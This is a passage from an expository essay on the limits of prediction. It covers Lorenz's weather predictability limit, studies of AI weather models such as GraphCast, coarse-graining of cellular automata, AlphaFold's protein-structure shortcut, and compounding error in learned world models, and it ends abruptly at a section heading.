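Under the chaos formula, better measurement always extends the forecast horizon, however slowly. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that this is not true of some systems. He proposed that certain fluids obey deterministic laws, yet no observer can distinguish them from systems governed partly by chance.

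Air moves in eddies of every size, from gusts a few metres across to storm systems thousands of kilometres wide. Small eddies turn over faster than large ones, so errors in them also grow faster. An error in the position of a gust soon makes the gust unpredictable, then spreads to the forecast of the slightly larger eddy around it, and so on up to the storm system. If forecasters start measuring eddies half as wide as before, they gain only the time an error takes to spread from those eddies to the next size up, and this gain shrinks with each further halving.

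Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, express the forecast horizon as the sum of the times an error takes to grow from each scale to the next larger one. The scales are numbered from largest to smallest, each half as wide as the one before. The time an error takes to reach scale j from the next smaller scale is roughly proportional to 2^(−βj), where β depends on the flow. If β is zero, every step takes equally long, and measuring finer and finer scales extends the horizon without limit. If β is positive, the sum is finite even with infinitely many steps, so finer measurements cannot extend the horizon beyond a fixed limit.

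For the atmosphere, Lorenz found β = 2/3. Each step then takes 63% as long as the step above it, and all the steps together take 2.7 times as long as the longest. If the longest took five days, the horizon would grow like this:

| Number of scales measured | Horizon in days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 13.4 |
| infinitely many | 13.5 |

The value of β depends on how the wind's energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. Let k be the wavenumber, which doubles when the eddies' width halves, and E(k) the energy at that wavenumber. If the time a step takes depends only on these two quantities, it must be proportional to (k³E(k))^(−1/2), because no other combination has the units of time. Lorenz assumed that E(k) falls as k^(−5/3), so the time falls as k^(−2/3). If the energy fell as k^(−3), the time would be the same at every scale.

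*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes the main objection to Lorenz's model, which is that he combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with an energy distribution that does not fit such flow. Leung and colleagues reply that later work found that predictability depends much more on the energy distribution than on the equation.

Lorenz's limit is compatible with a theorem that appears to contradict it. Mathematicians have proved that in a two-dimensional fluid with viscosity, a small enough starting error keeps the later error as small as one likes, for as long as one likes. Leung and colleagues show that with Lorenz's energy distribution, this guarantee gets weaker as a model includes smaller eddies, unless it includes even those that viscosity smooths away. In air these are millimetres across, and nobody could measure all of them. Lorenz's limit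 applies to any forecaster who cannot observe the whole atmosphere at that scale.

Lorenz put the limit for the atmosphere at slightly over two weeks. The argument that a limit exists is better founded than this estimate. Lorenz (1975) warned that the theory guaranteeing that predictability decays does not determine how fast it decays. The rate has to come from observations and detailed models.

### How far ahead the weather is predictable

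Forecasters usually score a weather forecast by its anomaly correlation, which compares the forecast's departures from the seasonal average with the real ones. A perfect forecast scores 1, one with no skill scores about 0, and they treat 0.6 as the lowest useful value. *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best forecasts stayed above 0.6 for about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier.

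Zhang and colleagues tested how much forecasts could still improve, using the 9-kilometre model of the European weather centre ECMWF. They ran groups of ten forecasts from slightly different starting states, for three dates in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The starting states differed by as much as the real measurement error at the time in one set of runs, and by a tenth of that in the other. The forecasts in each group drifted apart until they were as different as randomly chosen days of the same season, which took 10 to 12 days with realistic errors and 14 to 15 days with the smaller ones.

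One forecast from 24 December was badly wrong fifteen days ahead, even though it started with errors a tenth of the normal size. It predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States. Northern Europe had a severe cold spell, and temperatures over most of the United States were near normal.

Reducing measurement error tenfold extends the forecast horizon by three to five days, less than the chaos formula alone would give. Zhang and colleagues infer that halving the starting error would add about two days. If every halving added two days, as the formula implies, a tenfold reduction would add 6.6 days. Each further halving therefore adds less time, as Lorenz's argument implies.

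Their results fit a simple equation for the error ε, scaled so that 1 means no skill is left:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

The term aε is ordinary exponential growth. The constant b stands for the error that keeps arriving from small scales, such as thunderstorms, even when ε is almost zero. While ε is well below 1, the last factor hardly matters, and the time for an error to grow from δ to Δ is

T ≈ (1/a) ln((aΔ + b)/(aδ + b))

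When b = 0, this reduces to the chaos formula. When b is above zero, T levels off as δ shrinks, and even a perfect measurement gives a horizon of only (1/a) ln(1 + aΔ/b). When Zhang and colleagues reduced the starting error in their equation to one part in ten billion, the resulting curve almost matched the one for their smaller errors. They estimate that further improvement might extend the horizon by only hours or even minutes.

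The horizon also depends on the size of the feature being predicted. Even with the smaller starting errors, features less than 200 kilometres across became unpredictable in under three days, and those less than 1,000 kilometres across in under ten days.

All these figures describe how a model of the atmosphere behaves. Žagar and Szunyogh objected to the method, partly because of model error. Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, answered that model error has no bearing on the intrinsic limit, which by definition assumes a perfect model. The definition is sound, but the estimate relies on errors growing in the models as they do in real air. Zhang and colleagues concede this. Their best evidence that the models' error growth is realistic is that a second model with a 3-kilometre grid gave similar results, though they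 had the computing resources for only one pair of ten-day runs with it.

Forecasters estimate the present state of the atmosphere by combining millions of observations with a recent forecast. Better methods and more computing power produce a more accurate estimate from the same observations, so an AI system could reduce the starting error without new instruments, although Lorenz's limit would still apply.

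### Forecasts that stayed accurate for a month

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network trained on decades of weather data to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. To forecast further, GraphCast uses each prediction as input for the next.

For each of 732 starting times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim ran an ordinary forecast and compared it with the weather that followed. They then calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would have affected the forecast's error, adjusted the state to reduce that error, and ran the forecast again. They repeated this hundreds of times, first for two days of weather and then for longer periods, up to fourteen days.

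Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86% less squared error than the originals, so a typical error was a little over a third of its former size. The reduction was at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim extended the adjustment to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed above an anomaly correlation of 0.6, the threshold for a useful forecast, for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days.

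The method needs the later weather to find the starting state, so nobody can use it to make a forecast. Vonich and Hakim present it as proof that such starting states exist, but leave open whether anyone could identify them in time. Part of the correction, mainly a stronger circulation of air in the tropics, was similar from case to case. Adding only this average correction to the ordinary starting states reduced the error by 1–2%.

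The result is uncertain even as a proof of existence, because an adjusted starting state can improve a forecast by being closer to the real state of the atmosphere or by containing errors that happen to cancel GraphCast's own. To separate these effects, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a different neural network developed at Huawei. Four days ahead, where the improvement in Pangu-Weather was largest, its squared error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Their earlier study of a single heatwave had found similar gains in both models, but the larger sample did not. Some of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only part of the adjusted data and uses a finer grid, but much of the improvement seems to be specific to GraphCast.

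The weather after day 14 is a fairer test, because the 732 forecasts were adjusted without it. Their advantage over ordinary forecasts lasted until about day 30, but that figure overstates their foresight because the adjustment had kept them close to the real weather for the first two weeks. On day 14 they were about as accurate as an ordinary forecast on its fifth day, and such a forecast would probably keep some skill for another week or two even if the usual limit holds.

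### The missing butterfly effect

The other reason for doubt is that models like GraphCast lack the process that Lorenz's limit depends on, in which tiny errors grow fast at small scales and spread to larger ones. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) use "butterfly effect" to mean this process, not just any sensitivity to the starting state. They started an AI weather model from almost identical states and found that the differences grew only slowly.

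In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) repeated the test on six AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. They reduced the usual starting errors to a thousandth of their size and compared the results with a conventional simulation on a 2.5-kilometre grid. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, tiny errors grew quickly, but this growth was numerical noise, and in certain models it depended on the type of processor. All the runs began on the same date in June 2021, though they covered the whole globe.

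*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (September 2026) reports slightly more favourable results for four probabilistic models. Errors moved towards larger scales over time in all four models, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of errors at small scales.

If errors do not grow quickly in GraphCast, it is unsurprising that some starting state keeps it accurate for a month. Vonich and Hakim answer that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, which does include small eddies. They suggest that errors in those eddies may affect the large-scale weather only weakly, in which case AI models are right to leave the effect out. This is possible, but the search used the later weather to adjust the starting state, so it could have built the eddies' eventual effects into that state. A better test would be to run the adjusted states in a high-resolution physical model,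 which Vonich and Hakim propose as future work.

The disagreement has little practical effect on today's forecasts. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect becomes the main source of error only once starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Until then, the horizon roughly follows the chaos formula.

### Why AI models forecast well anyway

An estimate made decades ago was that forecasting weather from past data alone would require about 10^30 years of records. Current AI models learn to forecast from about forty years of records, but they don't reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small initial errors. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the success and the failure to training data that leave out small and fast motions.

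They tested this on Lorenz 96, a standard set of chaotic equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained networks of the same design on different parts of the data. A network trained on only the slow variables, at every tenth time step, predicted them well and showed no butterfly effect. Its errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate. In a network trained on the full data, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as in the true equations, and its predictions of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

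Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that the network with less information predicted better because it had learned the average influence of the fast variables without following each one, so errors in those variables did not carry into its forecasts. The old estimate of 10^30 years assumed a cruder method, which searched the records for a day almost identical to today and copied what came next. An estimate of what prediction requires can be wrong by many orders of magnitude if it assumes the wrong method.

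A network trained to run backwards on real weather data could also predict past weather, staying skilful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its forward counterpart. A conventional simulation fails almost at once when run backwards, because friction then amplifies small errors instead of damping them. The networks had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. Its four networks advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours at a time. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues went from the 24-hour network down to the one-hour network, tiny errors grew more realistically, but the useful forecast range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. This is weaker evidence than the Lorenz 96 experiment because the one-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day, so its own errors have more chances to accumulate (see "How errors build up in learned simulators").

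AI models have nonetheless changed practical forecasting. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that the best of them beat the leading physical models on many standard measures up to two weeks ahead, using orders of magnitude less computation. Forecasting centres are putting them into service, and *AICON* (2026) describes one operational global model. In Vonich and Hakim's experiment, each of the longest adjustments involved almost 600 GraphCast forecasts, of up to 32 days each, and took about four hours on one graphics processor. GraphCast used a much coarser grid than the physical models, so their computing times are not directly comparable.

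Forecasts now take less computation, but there is still a limit on how far ahead they can reach. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) found that differently designed AI models share more than 58% of the variance in their errors even fifteen days ahead, and attributes this overlap to limits on predictability. Some of it may instead come from training on the same data. AI models also have trouble forecasting extremes unlike any in their training data, which may be when a forecast matters most.

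### What remains predictable

When forecasters can no longer predict a system's exact path, they can still estimate probabilities. The standard method is to run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states that all fit the observations. If ten out of fifty forecasts predict frost, the estimated chance of frost is 20%. As errors grow, the forecasts spread out until the ensemble's probabilities match the historical frequencies for that time of year. AI models that need little computation make large ensembles practical, but if small errors grow too slowly in a model, its forecasts can spread too little and make the estimated probabilities overconfident.

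Vonich and Hakim cite a finding that ensembles keep some skill for up to about 23 days. According to Leung and colleagues, the gain beyond two weeks comes mainly from predicting averages over several days and from slowly changing parts of the climate. An ensemble might show that the third week of January will probably be colder than usual, although nobody can say which day will be coldest.

The long-run statistics of a chaotic system can stay predictable indefinitely. After twenty doublings, the number in the earlier example could be anywhere between 0 and 1, but for almost every starting number, half of the values it takes in the long run will be above one half. Heninger and Johnson accept that many chaotic systems are predictable in this sense, and that an AI system might be better than people at finding the patterns.

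They name two exceptions. In *non-stationary* chaos, the statistics change unpredictably over time, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones. In *multistable* chaos, the system can settle into different kinds of behaviour depending on how it starts. Suppose the pinball could drop into either of two closed chambers, one with three disks and one with ten. How often it hit a disk from then on would depend on which chamber it entered, and if it had already bounced a dozen times, the chamber would be as hard to predict as the next bounce.

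## Predicting from a coarser description

A long-run average is an abstraction, since it leaves out most of a system's detail. For some systems and questions, leaving out detail adds no model error, although Lawrence's second premise is that it does.

### When an abstraction loses nothing

Let *a* be the full state of a system and *f* the rule that advances it. Let P be the simplification, and *g* a simpler rule that advances the simplified states. The abstraction predicts without loss if, for every state *a*,

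P(f(a)) = g(P(a))

On the left, the predictor runs the full rule and then simplifies the result. On the right, it simplifies first and then runs the simple rule. If the two results always agree after one step, they agree after any number of steps, so no error accumulates.

Rule 128 is an elementary automaton in which a cell is live at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are live now. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, use it as their first example. They merge the cells into pairs and count a pair as live only if both its cells are live. One step of the merged row stands for two steps of the full row:

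| | Full row | Merged row |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `11 11 11 11 01 11` | `1 1 1 1 0 1` |
| Two steps of the full rule, or one of the merged rule | `00 11 11 00 00 00` | `0 1 1 0 0 0` |

The merged row also follows Rule 128. Both cells of a pair are live after two steps only if all six cells in that pair and the two pairs beside it were live at the start, which means all three merged cells were live.

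Most ways of merging cells fail. Suppose a pair counts as live if at least one of its cells is live. Then `11 11 11` and `01 01 01` both become `1 1 1`, but two steps later the middle pair is `11` in the first case and `00` in the second. The merged row doesn't determine its own future, so no rule *g* exists for this way of merging.

A lossless abstraction can exist even where small differences spread without limit. Under Rule 146, a cell is live at the next step if it and both neighbours are live, or if it is dead and exactly one neighbour is live. The resulting patterns look random, and changing one cell can affect cells ever further away. But the second condition never produces more than two live cells side by side, so three adjacent live cells can only come from five one step earlier, and from nine three steps earlier. So if a predictor merges cells into blocks of three and counts a block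 as live only when all three cells are, the merged row follows Rule 128 exactly, and the small differences spreading through the original row never affect it.

When the rules involve chance, the condition applies to probabilities. A coarse description is self-contained if knowing every detail of the past would not improve predictions of the coarse future. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares such a description to software. When a program computes c = a + b, the result depends on the values of a and b, not on what each electron in the transistors is doing.

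### The search over 256 automata

Israeli and Goldenfeld wanted to know how common such simplifications are, so they looked for them in all 256 elementary automata. For each rule they did the following:

1. They chose a block size N and worked out what happens to a block over N steps, for every arrangement of that block and its two neighbours. There are 2^(3N) arrangements.
2. They chose a way of merging the 2^N possible blocks into fewer states.
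3. They checked whether arrangements that look the same after merging always lead to results that look the same. If so, those results make up the coarse rule. If not, they tried another way of merging, or another block size.

They carried out the second step in two ways. For blocks of up to four cells, they tried every way of sorting the blocks into "live" and "dead" (65,534 ways for four cells). They also tried merging just two kinds of block, then merging any others as needed for consistency. The second method can produce a coarse rule with more than two states.

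Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version of 240 of the 256 rules. The sixteen failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the rules produced by mirroring them, swapping live and dead cells, or both. Rule 154 behaves fairly simply, so the failures were not limited to rules with complicated behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed for lack of computing power and that larger blocks would work.

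Some of the 240 rules, including Rule 110, are as complex as an automaton can be. Rule 110 can run any computer program, yet *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, a shorter article on the same search, reports a coarse version of it. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude there that irreducibility, the lack of any shortcut for predicting the full detail, is a poor measure of a physical system's complexity, because physicists usually ask only coarse questions.

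### What survives the simplification

The coarse version of Rule 110 is of little use for prediction. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so the sequence can appear only in the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of five and counted a block as live if it was 01010 and dead otherwise. After one step, every block is dead and stays dead. The coarse version therefore gives a forecast that is correct forever, but it predicts only that 01010 will not appear, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial.

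The coarse version of Rule 146 is a better example, though it also soon becomes uninteresting. In a random starting row, each block of three cells has a 1 in 8 chance of being fully live. A block is still live after one coarse step only if it and both its neighbours were live at the start, which has a probability of 1 in 512. After two coarse steps, the probability is 1 in 32,768. The coarse description soon predicts dead blocks almost everywhere, while the full row keeps changing in complicated ways.

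Israeli and Goldenfeld's most convincing universal example is a fourteen-state automaton that Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed to imitate any other automaton. The design leaves some entries in the rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these so that the cell stays unchanged. By merging cells in pairs, they obtained a four-state description in which nothing ever changes. It correctly locates three kinds of permanent structure in the full pattern but omits everything that moves between them.

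Rule 184, a simple model of single-lane traffic, has a coarse version that still predicts where traffic flows and where it jams. Each live cell is a car, which moves one cell to the right whenever that cell is empty. The coarse version merges cells into pairs and records only whether each pair is empty, half full or full. Larger blocks require more information than the number of cars, but still far fewer states than the detailed model. According to a formula that Israeli and Goldenfeld fitted to their results, a block of ten cells needs 21 coarse states instead of 1,024 detailed ones.

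So the search shows that an irreducible system can have predictable aspects, but a predictor does not get to choose which ones. A dispatcher who needs to know when the last parcel will arrive gains nothing from an exact forecast of some other quantity. (An abstraction chosen for the decision at hand is a subject of "Planning when possible futures multiply".)

### Finding an abstraction can be hard

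There are 2^(2^N) ways to sort blocks of N cells into two groups, or about 3.4 × 10^38 for seven cells. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) describes a program that avoids checking them one by one. The program assigns one block at a time to a group, works out which other assignments follow, and backtracks as soon as it reaches a contradiction. For blocks of up to four cells, it needed about 1/200 as many comparisons as the older method. On an ordinary laptop, it covered every pair of elementary rules for block sizes up to seven.

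A better algorithm found abstractions that more computing power alone would have been very slow to find. But the computation required still grew about tenfold with each cell added to the block, and searching larger blocks added little. Song and Grochow found 56 new cases of one elementary rule simplifying to another, all with blocks of five or six cells and none with seven. Nobody knows whether larger blocks would yield coarse versions of the sixteen rules for which Israeli and Goldenfeld found none, and Song and Grochow point out that there is no method for proving that a rule has no coarse version.

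There may be no general method. *On the Conjugacy Problem of Cellular Automata* (Kari and Jalonen, 2019) proves that no program can decide, for every pair of one-dimensional automata, whether one is a simplified version of the other under the condition above. This problem is closely related to Israeli and Goldenfeld's but not identical, because it matches the two automata step for step, while theirs lets one coarse step stand for several full ones. For any fixed block size, a computer can always settle the question by checking every case.

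Similar results exist for models of physical matter. In the Ising model of a magnet, each site on a grid points up or down and interacts with its neighbours. *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) shows how to choose the interactions so that the lowest-energy state of an infinite grid encodes the whole history of a cellular automaton. Finding the grid's overall magnetisation could then require knowing the outcome of an arbitrary computation, so no general method can find it. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) proves a similar result about the abstraction itself. For some infinite systems, no program can tell which variables will become relevant to a coarse description, even given a complete list of those it might ever need.

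Both results depend on the system being infinite. In a finite deterministic system, the history eventually repeats, so an exhaustive search would answer Palessandro's question. The difficulty for real predictors is the amount of computation this search requires, which Palessandro notes could take hopelessly long.

Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that almost every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale. They reason that the rule table for large blocks, though enormous, contains a great deal of regularity because a short program can generate it from the original rule. Using pairs of cells, they could simplify about a third of the elementary rules. By comparison, only about one in sixteen million randomly chosen four-state rules could be simplified. They have numerical evidence but no proof, and one of their two experiments counted only simplifications of the trivial kind found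 for Rule 110.

### Why nature allows useful abstractions

In a litre of air at room temperature and normal pressure, each molecule travels around 70 nanometres between collisions, nearly 200 times its own width. By the reasoning used for the pinball, each collision multiplies an error in the molecule's path by more than 300. An error of one ten-billionth of a molecule's width grows to the full width in about four collisions, which take less than a nanosecond.

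*Prediction* (Sornette and Osorio, 2010) contrasts these paths with the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature above absolute zero and R a constant. If someone seals the litre of air and heats it from 20°C to 80°C (293 to 353 kelvins), the pressure rises by a factor of 353/293, or about 20%. Calculating this takes one division, even though the air contains more than 10^22 molecules whose individual paths are unpredictable.

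Three features of the gas make this possible.

The first is that some quantities are *conserved*. A collision passes energy from one molecule to another but leaves the total unchanged, and no molecules leave the sealed bottle. Collisions quickly scramble nearly everything else about the starting state, so these totals are almost all that still matters a moment later. Rule 184 similarly conserves the number of cars.

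The gas also has *separated time scales*. A sound wave takes about 0.3 milliseconds to cross a ten-centimetre bottle, and in that time each molecule collides about two million times. The molecules settle into their usual spread of speeds long before the pressure changes noticeably, so a predictor tracking the pressure can assume at every moment that the speeds have already settled.

Finally, pressure is an *average over many parts*. When N molecules move almost independently, the random variation in their combined effect is roughly 1/√N of the total. For the whole litre, this is less than one part in a hundred billion. A cube of air ten nanometres wide contains only about 25 molecules, so the variation is about 20%.

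Averaging also explains why many different small-scale rules produce the same large-scale behaviour. Suppose one particle hops one place left or right each second with equal probability. Another stays still three-quarters of the time and otherwise hops two places, also left or right with equal probability. After one second their possible positions differ completely. After a hundred seconds both have nearly the same bell-shaped distribution, because their average squared hop length is the same, and both are typically about ten places from the start. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013) describes this pattern in models of diffusion and magnets. As time and distance grow, predictions come to depend on only a few combinations of the detailed parameters, such as the diffusion constant. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and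 Beyond* (2015) argues that this is why physicists could often write down correct large-scale theories before anyone knew the small-scale ones.

These simplifications hold only for questions about large-scale behavior. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) notes that the Ising model has a simple theory only for long distances and long times.

Abstractions fail when a small cause can have a large effect. If the bottle also contains petrol vapour, a spark too small to measurably change the average temperature can make the whole mixture explode, and the ideal gas law on its own cannot predict this. Abstractions also fail when there is no gap between scales. Wherever a weather model's cutoff between large and small eddies is set, the eddies just below it are almost as large and slow as those just above. Their effect doesn't average out, so the model has to estimate it, with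 some error. Even so, Sornette and Osorio note that vortices in a turbulent flow can hold together and make its large-scale motion more predictable than the number of moving parts would suggest.

Lawrence's second premise therefore holds for the weather, fails almost entirely for a bottle of air, and holds to an unknown degree for much in between, including human behaviour.

### Protein folding, a process that looked too complex to simulate

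A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. Many proteins fold into one particular shape, often in less than a second, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Predicting the shape from the sequence of amino acids was an open problem for about fifty years.

The biologist Cyrus Levinthal argued in 1969 that proteins do not fold by randomly trying every possible shape, because there are too many. In a common version of his argument, each amino acid can take three positions, so a chain of 100 has 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take about 10^27 years. If each amino acid could find its best position regardless of the others, 300 trials would be enough. Amino acids do affect one another, but forces between nearby ones guide the chain, so it visits only a tiny fraction of the possible shapes.

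Computer scientists later found a more formal difficulty in the *HP model*, which treats a protein as a string of beads on a grid. Each bead is either water-repelling (H) or water-attracting (P), and the best fold has the most pairs of H beads next to each other. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the best fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard, and another group proved the same for a two-dimensional grid. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no efficient method finds the best fold for every sequence.

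The proof has little bearing on real proteins, because it concerns the hardest possible sequences. A protein that needed an exponential search to reach its best shape would not reach it, and cells could hardly use such a protein. Evolution has favoured sequences that fold quickly and reliably, and their shapes may be much easier to predict.

Direct simulation of protein folding is possible but slow. In 2011, Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues at D. E. Shaw Research reported simulating the folding of twelve small proteins, each 10 to 80 amino acids long, on a computer built for the purpose. Each step of such a simulation covers about 2.5 femtoseconds, so one millisecond of folding takes 400 billion steps. Larger proteins have more atoms and often take much longer to fold.

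### How AlphaFold avoids the simulation

In *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), John Jumper and colleagues at Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how the chain folds.

It starts by searching databases for related proteins in other species and lining up their sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often makes a matching change in the other advantageous, so positions that vary together over evolution are probably close together in space. The network combines this evidence with patterns learned from more than 100,000 experimentally measured protein shapes. It estimates how each pair of amino acids is related, uses this to calculate a position for every atom, and feeds the result back in several times to refine it.

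In a 2020 competition to predict unpublished protein shapes, half of AlphaFold's predictions had a backbone error of about one ångström or less, which is smaller than the width of an atom. The next best method's median error was almost three times as large.

Levinthal's count and the NP-hardness proofs are correct, but machines can still predict protein shapes. The count concerns an exhaustive search and the proofs concern a method that works for every sequence, and biologists needed neither. Lawrence's first premise has the same weakness, because exact simulation can take far too much computation even when the question that matters takes little to answer.

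AlphaFold is weaker evidence that prediction can improve quickly without new data. Experimenters had spent half a century measuring the protein shapes in its training set, and natural selection had already eliminated most of the nonworking sequences among the billions that arose. AlphaFold uses what it learned from these data instead of simulation, and it is less reliable where the data are sparse. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about thirty related sequences to compare.

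However, the network has learned more than a list of past cases. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued in 2022 that it has learned roughly which shapes are physically stable, and uses the related sequences mainly to find a good starting point for its search. The network can often assess whether a proposed shape is right without any related sequences, which supports their argument. Experiments are needed to determine how far this knowledge extends beyond the training data.

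### What the shortcut leaves out

Most of the measured shapes are snapshots of a protein at rest, but many proteins must move to function, and some switch between two quite different folds. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold 2 on these fold-switching proteins in 2022. In 94% of cases, it predicted one of the two known folds and missed the other, often with fairly high confidence. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts the shapes of proteins bound to other molecules, but its developers say it still predicts static structures and not how molecules move in solution.

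Changing a single amino acid can stop a protein from folding, but Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters found in 2022 that AlphaFold 2 still predicted a normal fold for mutated proteins that experiments had shown to be disrupted. AlphaFold 2 bases its predictions on related sequences, which are almost the same with or without the mutation, and it was trained on databases of measured structures, which contain few proteins that failed to fold. A physical simulation would not need examples of the failure, provided that its forces were accurate enough and there was enough computing power to run it.

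Developers have begun to fill these gaps with other kinds of data. BioEmu, which Microsoft researchers described in 2025, generates a range of shapes that a protein takes and estimates how common each one is, but doesn't predict the order in which they occur. Its developers trained it on measured structures, experiments on protein stability and more than 200 milliseconds of simulated motion. At 2.5 femtoseconds a step, that motion required about 80 trillion steps of the kind of simulation BioEmu is meant to replace.

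## How errors build up in learned simulators

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape directly from its sequence. A robot carrying a full cup across a table can't plan this way, because a movement that ends in the right place may still spill the tea, so it needs to predict the states in between. Nobody has written down exact rules for how cups, tables and rubber grippers behave together, so the robot has to use rules learned from recordings. A learned simulator that predicts how a scene will change in response to actions is called a *world model*.

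### How a world model predicts

Suppose the robot has one arm and one camera, and its developers have trained a world model on recordings of the arm at work. The model then predicts as follows:

1. It takes in the last few camera images and the arm's next action, such as "move two centimetres left".
2. A network called an encoder turns the images into a list of numbers that describes the scene.
3. A second network, the predictor, combines this list with the action and calculates the list for the next moment. Many predictors give probabilities for several possible next states, and the program picks one at random in those proportions.
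4. Some models turn the result back into an image. Others leave it as numbers.
5. To look another step ahead, the program adds the predicted state and the next action to the input and runs the predictor again. The resulting chain of predictions is a *rollout*.

In ordinary training, every input comes from a recording, but in a rollout, the inputs from the second step on include the model's own predictions. If the first prediction puts the cup three millimetres too low, its base is inside the table. No recording contains a cup sunk into a table, so the network was never trained to predict what happens next. It may predict that the cup keeps sinking or merges with the wood, which makes the next input even less like the recordings.

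In *compounding error*, each step carries over the error from the step before and adds a new one, and the new errors tend to grow as the inputs become less like the training data. A model that gets every step exactly right, like the network trained on Rule 110, accumulates no error.

### The simulation lemma

A result called the *simulation lemma* limits how much harm these errors can do. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in reinforcement learning, the field in which programs learn from rewards which actions to take. A program has a fixed policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and estimates the total reward it will collect by running that policy in an imperfect model. The lemma gives the largest possible gap between this estimate and the truth. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, write it like this:

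|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

- V(s) is the true value of starting in state s, meaning the total reward the policy can expect from there on. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1.
- V̂(s) is the value according to the model.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. The sum of all these weights, 1/(1 − γ), is the *effective horizon*. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps.
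- ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for a single step.
- ε_T is the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, adding up the differences over all possible states. Half of it is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong states, so ε_T = 0.02 means that up to 1% is misplaced.

An error in a predicted reward affects only one step, so the first term grows in proportion to the effective horizon. An error in a predicted state can make the predictions of all later rewards wrong, and those rewards can add up to one effective horizon's worth. Such an error can occur at any step over about one effective horizon, so the second term grows with the square of the effective horizon.

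The total possible reward also grows with the effective horizon, so the error as a share of that total grows only in proportion to the horizon. A model that is ten times as accurate can therefore predict about ten times as far ahead with the same relative error.

### A one per cent chance of a fatal error

Suppose each step of a rollout has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the rest of the rollout, and is otherwise exactly right. The chance that the rollout is still right after t steps is 0.99^t, which falls to one half after about 69 steps. If the chance of an error is 0.1% per step, it falls to one half after about 693 steps.

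Lobel and Parr prove that no model which misplaces at most 1% of the probability per step can do worse than this. After t steps, at least 0.99^t of its predicted probability still agrees with the truth. The usual proofs of the simulation lemma in effect let the model misplace another 1% at every step without end, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. By avoiding this, Lobel and Parr get a lower limit on the error. With ε_T = 0.02 and no error in the rewards, the two limits compare like this:

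| Effective horizon (steps) | Largest possible total reward | Error allowed by the original lemma | Error allowed by Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The lemma's limit on error grows with the square of the horizon, and at a thousand steps it is ten times larger than the most reward the program could collect. Lobel and Parr's limit cannot be lowered, because they describe a case that reaches it. In that case, the true state gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the model wrongly predicts a 1% chance per step of moving to a state that gives no reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress must come from training models differently rather than from better mathematics.

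### Why tenfold accuracy sometimes buys much less

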